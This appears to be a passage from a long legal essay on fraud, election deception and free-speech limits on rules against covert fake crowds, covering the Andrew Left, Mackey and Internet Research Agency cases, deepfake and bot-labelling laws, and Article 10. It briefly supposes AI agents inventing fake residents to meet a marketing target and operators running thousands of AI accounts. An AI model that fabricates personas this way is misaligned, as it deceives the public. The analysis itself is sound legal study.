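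Prosecutors accused Left of misleading people about himself. People usually have no duty to reveal their trading plans, but someone who says he is buying may not leave out facts, such as an order to sell that afternoon, if the omission makes his statement misleading. In 2023 a New York judge had applied this half-truth theory to Steven Gallagher, the Twitter stock promoter, holding that anyone who publicly recommends shares takes on a "duty to tell the whole truth".

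Some of Left's alleged statements were worse than half-truths. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) reports that in January 2019 he called the streaming company Roku "uninvestible" and later said he was watching it "from the side". Prosecutors said he made $700,000 that day by betting against it. They also accused him of concealing payments, partly by using invoices for consulting work he never did, from hedge funds that had advance notice of his reports.

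Left argued that the First Amendment protected his opinions and that a duty to publish his trading plans would be compelled speech, subject to strict scrutiny. He also argued that his readers had lost no property, since they got the shares they paid for. The trial court rejected these arguments. On 1 June the jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, one for the overall scheme and 12 for particular trades.

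The verdict against Left could still be overturned. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the jurors filled in an outdated form and also found him guilty on an eighteenth count, lying to a federal agent, which was never part of the trial. His lawyer asked for a mistrial. Judge Virginia Phillips scheduled sentencing for 31 August, and the scheme count alone carries a maximum of 25 years. In the last week of August, Left still intended to appeal after sentencing.

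### The objections of short sellers

Andrew Left told the jury that no law specifies how long a trader must hold a position after commenting on it. In 2025 he had petitioned the SEC to set out the rule, asking whether someone who predicts a rise must wait a certain number of days, or for a particular price, before selling (quoted in Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues, 2026, *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary*).

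Short sellers are among the few people paid to expose bad companies. Suppose one borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at $10 and publishes evidence that they are worth $4. The price falls to $8. Buying the shares back immediately earns $2,000, while waiting for $4 risks a loss if the company issues a plausible denial or receives a takeover offer. If the law made short sellers wait to take their profits, fewer of them would do the research. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict "will scare them into silence".

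Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects to the jury instructions in Andrew Left's trial. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports his view that the instructions took their half-truth rule from *Omnicare*, a Supreme Court case about statements a company makes when it registers shares for sale. Left was not selling shares in his own company and owed his Twitter followers no special loyalty.

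Others think the government singled Left out. Of the roughly two dozen short sellers investigators looked at, only Left was charged. He told Semafor that Elon Musk had faced only a civil case over a tweet about Tesla, though Musk was far better placed to move its price.

The short seller Marc Cohodes disagrees, calling it a "smash and grab" to publish criticism and then buy the shares back, and comparing this to a pump and dump. Anders, Flodr and Holt (2026) write in *DOJ Secures Securities Fraud Verdict Against Short Seller* that a short seller's report can badly damage a company even if the report's claims lack merit.

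Left's critics seem to have a stronger case on Roku, where the alleged lie was simple, than on Nvidia, where he did buy the shares he said he was buying. The dispute over his disclaimer shows how much a small difference in wording can matter. The disclaimer said that he might trade at any time, and prosecutors replied that he should have said he would. Telling the whole truth therefore takes about one sentence, which other short sellers have already added. Muddy Waters used to tell readers that it intended to start closing a substantial majority of its bet on publication, and now adds "possibly all". A rule this easy to follow should not silence many honest researchers, though a warning on every report may soon become uninformative.

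Other courts are moving in the same direction. In October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, revived a case against a group of social media stock promoters. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) says they were charged with using social media to induce people to buy shares through misleading statements about the traders' own activity. Prosecutors had charged eight men in 2022 over about $114 million in profits, but a Texas judge dismissed the case in 2024, reasoning that their followers had lost information, not property.

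These cases resemble the argument from false signals, because the deception was about the speaker, not the subject. But nobody would prosecute a politician for praising a bill he privately despises, though he is just as insincere as Left was about his $165 target. Left's insincerity, unlike the politician's, was part of a trade.

### Douglass Mackey's voting memes

Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, Douglass Mackey told Hillary Clinton's supporters to avoid the queue and vote by text message, which is not possible. He posted the instructions on Twitter, where he had about 58,000 followers under the name Ricky Vaughn, in images made to look like Clinton advertisements. The number he gave received texts from at least 4,900 telephone numbers.

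No federal law specifically banned such a post, so prosecutors used an 1870 law against conspiring to injure people in the exercise of their rights. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction and ordered his acquittal. Other people had discussed and improved the images in private message groups, but the prosecution had not proved that Mackey saw those discussions or agreed to take part. Posting the images was not by itself a conspiracy, even if he intended to cheat voters. The court did not need to decide whether the First Amendment protected the posts.

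The First Amendment probably doesn't stop states from banning messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Pearlstein points out that the Supreme Court has said in passing that states may do this. Anyone can check such a message against the election rules, and the victim loses a vote, which is one of the most definite losses in politics.

The reversal matters for AI swarms because a conspiracy needs at least two people, and an operator who runs 5,000 accounts alone with AI agents has no co-conspirators. In 2016 a large fake campaign nearly always involved more than one person, so prosecutors could charge conspiracy and had witnesses and messages as evidence.

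### The charges against the Internet Research Agency

The 2018 indictment of Russia's Internet Research Agency also relied on conspiracy, mainly conspiracy to defraud the United States, which includes obstructing a government agency by deceit. Foreigners may not spend money on American elections, and people who do political work for a foreign employer must register with the Justice Department. Prosecutors said that by posing as Americans, the staff had kept government agencies from enforcing these rules. They also charged some of the defendants with stealing real Americans' identities to open bank and payment accounts.

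Prosecutors did not have to show that any post was false. Concord Management, which contested the case, argued that Congress had never made it a crime to pretend to be someone else while discussing politics. In November 2018 the judge let the main charge stand because the alleged deceit was against the government and did not have to break any other law. Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord before it reached a jury.

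The theory would not work against the resident with a grudge, who has no foreign employer and spends too little to report. The foreign operator is also an easier target constitutionally, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Their American readers do have such rights, and in 1965 the Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A ban on foreign messages would therefore be harder to defend than a ban on foreigners posing as the reader's neighbours, because the disguise deprives the reader of information.

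### A ban on false political claims

Courts would almost certainly strike down a general ban on political lies. Federal appeals courts struck down a Minnesota law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot measures in 2014 and an Ohio law on false statements about candidates in 2016. Ohio let anyone file a complaint with a state commission, so a rival could tie up a campaign in hearings for the last few weeks before the vote, even if the commission never found a lie.

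Laws on election deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people) have run into the same objections. In 2024 California banned materially deceptive content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. Christopher Kohls, a political parodist who had used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, sued. The law allowed parody if it carried a label, but the required label would have filled his screen. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

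In January 2025 a federal judge declined to suspend Minnesota's deepfake law, but did not rule on the merits of the challenge. The judge declined because the law did not seem to cover Kohls's openly labelled parodies and because a state legislator who had joined him had waited too long to sue.

A narrow rule would have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge. It might cover a realistic recording of something a candidate never said, published by someone who knows it is fake and wants viewers to believe it. Such a rule would be close to defamation law, under which candidates can already sue. It would cover the false video about James Talarico, though the people behind the video were beyond the law's reach.

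### A ban on covert fake crowds

No American court seems to have ruled on a law like the draft definition. The nearest Supreme Court decision may be *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in 1988 and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for not giving her name and address. The Court ruled for her, calling anonymity a shield against the tyranny of the majority.

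Ohio punished McIntyre for leaving her name off her leaflets, not for exaggerating her numbers. She was one woman writing as a group, which resembles a fake crowd, but the law also applied to truthful leaflets by genuine groups. The draft would let her hide her name and would apply only if she had invented many separate parents and written a leaflet in the name of each.

A court would first have to decide how strictly to examine the draft. A judge might call it content-neutral, like a limit on loudspeakers, because it covers fake crowds on any subject and on either side of an argument. The government would then need a significant interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. A challenger would reply that the offence depends on a false impression of how many people hold a view, which a court can find only by reading the messages. If the court agreed, it would apply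 strict scrutiny. Legislators could improve the draft's chances of surviving by leaving politics out of the wording, because a ban on only fake political crowds would clearly depend on content.

Both sides can cite *Alvarez*. Lying about how many people agree with you is a lie like any other, and the Court preferred to answer lies with the truth, for example by publishing a list of real medal winners. But a resident cannot answer a fake crowd that looks real, and only the network can publish the equivalent of that list. The justices also accepted laws against impersonating officials, because these protect the working of government and not merely the truth. Pearlstein would build on that reasoning. She thinks courts already let governments restrict speech to protect democratic institutions, as when the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place,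 and that courts should openly admit they do this.

She also identifies the main weakness, which is that under strict scrutiny the government may need evidence of a direct causal link between the speech it restricts and the harm it wants to prevent. If the offence is based on conduct, prosecutors do not have to prove an effect at trial, but a judge deciding whether the law is necessary will still ask about it, and the evidence from real campaigns and experiments is mixed. Legislators would be safer justifying the law by the false count itself, which a network's records can establish, than by a claim to protect public opinion.

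A law against belief manipulation could most safely begin with official counts, such as petition signatures. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed Washington State to release the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because publicity helps to expose invalid signatures. If a state may check who signed, it can presumably punish someone who invents 5,000 signatories, and the same reasoning could largely apply to government consultations.

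Duties on social networks raise a separate problem because the networks also have First Amendment rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the justices said that a platform's selection and ranking of other people's posts is expressive, like a newspaper editor's work. A network is free to remove fake crowds, but a law telling it how to rank posts would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. When the Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it relied on the data the app collected and not on the danger of secret manipulation. Justice Neil Gorsuch approved of that choice, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" A duty to keep records of linked accounts and show them to auditors would be easier to defend than a duty to demote a topic.

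### A duty to label bots

A law requiring bots to be labeled compels speech, which the Supreme Court treats with suspicion. The Court is more lenient when the government requires advertisers to state plain, uncontroversial facts so that customers are not misled, so a filter company's bots could probably be required to carry a label. For a political bot, supporters would have to argue that the label is like the notice of who paid for a campaign advertisement, a requirement the Court upheld by eight votes to one in *Citizens United* (2010).

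In a 2019 article in the *UCLA Law Review*, Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned that enforcing bot-labelling rules would endanger anonymous people. If a rival reports a pseudonymous account as an unlabelled bot, its owner must prove they are human to clear the matter up, which may mean giving their name. A hostile official could use this to unmask critics. Anonymous credentials would reduce this risk.

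The label has also become harder to define. California's bot law covers accounts that post almost entirely by themselves, but many people now ask an AI model to tidy or draft their posts. Requiring all of them to disclose this would burden a lot of ordinary speech and tell readers very little.

### A duty to disclose paid promotion

Of the four rules, disclosure of payment has the best precedent in finance. Since 1933, Section 17(b) of the Securities Act has required anyone who publicises a share in return for payment from the company, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. This applies even if the statement is accurate and the speaker believes it. In 2022 Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle a case over an Instagram post about a cryptocurrency. She had marked the post as an advertisement but had not disclosed the $250,000 she received for it. In 2005 an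 appeals court upheld the section against a First Amendment challenge in the case of a promoter who had praised a company without disclosing that it was paying him.

Section 17(b) applies only to payments from issuers, underwriters and dealers. Left's alleged payments came from hedge funds, which are not normally any of these, so prosecutors needed the broader law of fraud. A political version of the section should cover payments from anyone.

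American election law requires campaigns to report their spending and identify themselves on the advertisements they buy, but the Federal Election Commission has declined to require influencers to tell followers that a campaign is paying them. Texas and California have required such disclosure since 2024. A similar national rule would have had to extend beyond elections to public policy to cover the influencers who promoted articles favouring chip sales to China.

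Courts would probably accept a rule requiring paid speakers to disclose that they were paid and by whom. They have been less tolerant of rules that expose an organization's supporters. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the names of charities' major donors, because the state had gathered far more than it needed and donors feared reprisals. A rule about payment for a specific post avoids most of that difficulty, but it would not affect the tap-water operator, who pays nobody to speak.

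### Whether AI output is speech

Nobody has settled whether the First Amendment protects what an AI model writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that AI output should be protected, mainly because people have a right to receive information and to use AI models to create their own speech. Peter Salib has argued that it should not be, because no person decides what a model will write, so its words do not express anybody's message.

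Whether AI output is itself speech matters less for fake crowds than it first appears. An operator who tells agents to spread worry about the water is using them to speak, as a pamphleteer uses a printing press, and can claim whatever protection the message would have had in the operator's own words. The marketing firm whose agents invented residents to meet a target has a weaker claim, because it had no message to express. If courts decided that unprompted output is not speech, governments would have considerable freedom to regulate agents that act on their own. But they might then also regulate chatbots that give accurate answers they dislike, and users would lose access to those answers.

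### Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, including Britain and every EU member. A government may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of several listed aims, such as protecting public safety or the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society. In practice, judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate and allow national authorities some discretion. Because they do not first sort speech into protected and unprotected categories, they can directly assess whether a restriction on fake crowds is proportionate.

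That allows some rules that American courts would reject. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. It accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise distort public debate, even though the advertisement in this case came from a small charity.

The court still protects people who spread false political claims. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), Ukraine had given a lawyer a suspended five-year prison sentence for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper shortly before an election. The newspaper reported that President Leonid Kuchma was dead. The court found a violation of the lawyer's freedom of expression because he had not written the report, the government had not shown that he meant to deceive voters, and the penalty was far too heavy.

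The European Court of Human Rights also weighs anonymity against other interests rather than protecting it absolutely. In 2021 it ruled against Austria because Austrian judges had ordered a newspaper to identify people who posted hostile comments about politicians, without considering how the loss of anonymity would affect debate. The ruling left open the possibility that the commenters could be identified.

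Governments are not obliged to pass a law against fake crowds either. In *Bradshaw v. United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in July 2025, three former members of Parliament complained that Britain had done too little about Russian interference in its elections. The court agreed that states should not stand by when there is a real threat to a democratic vote, but it found that Britain's response fell within its discretion. It also noted that measures against interference can endanger free expression.

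The draft definition would probably be acceptable under Article 10 if the usual penalty were a fine and satire were exempt. A European court could also accept the law but find it disproportionate to punish the lone chemist who used 50 fake accounts to warn the town about water that really was contaminated. An American judge has less room to do that, because the argument is mostly about whether the law itself is valid, so American legislators would need to write an exception for cases like hers into the text.
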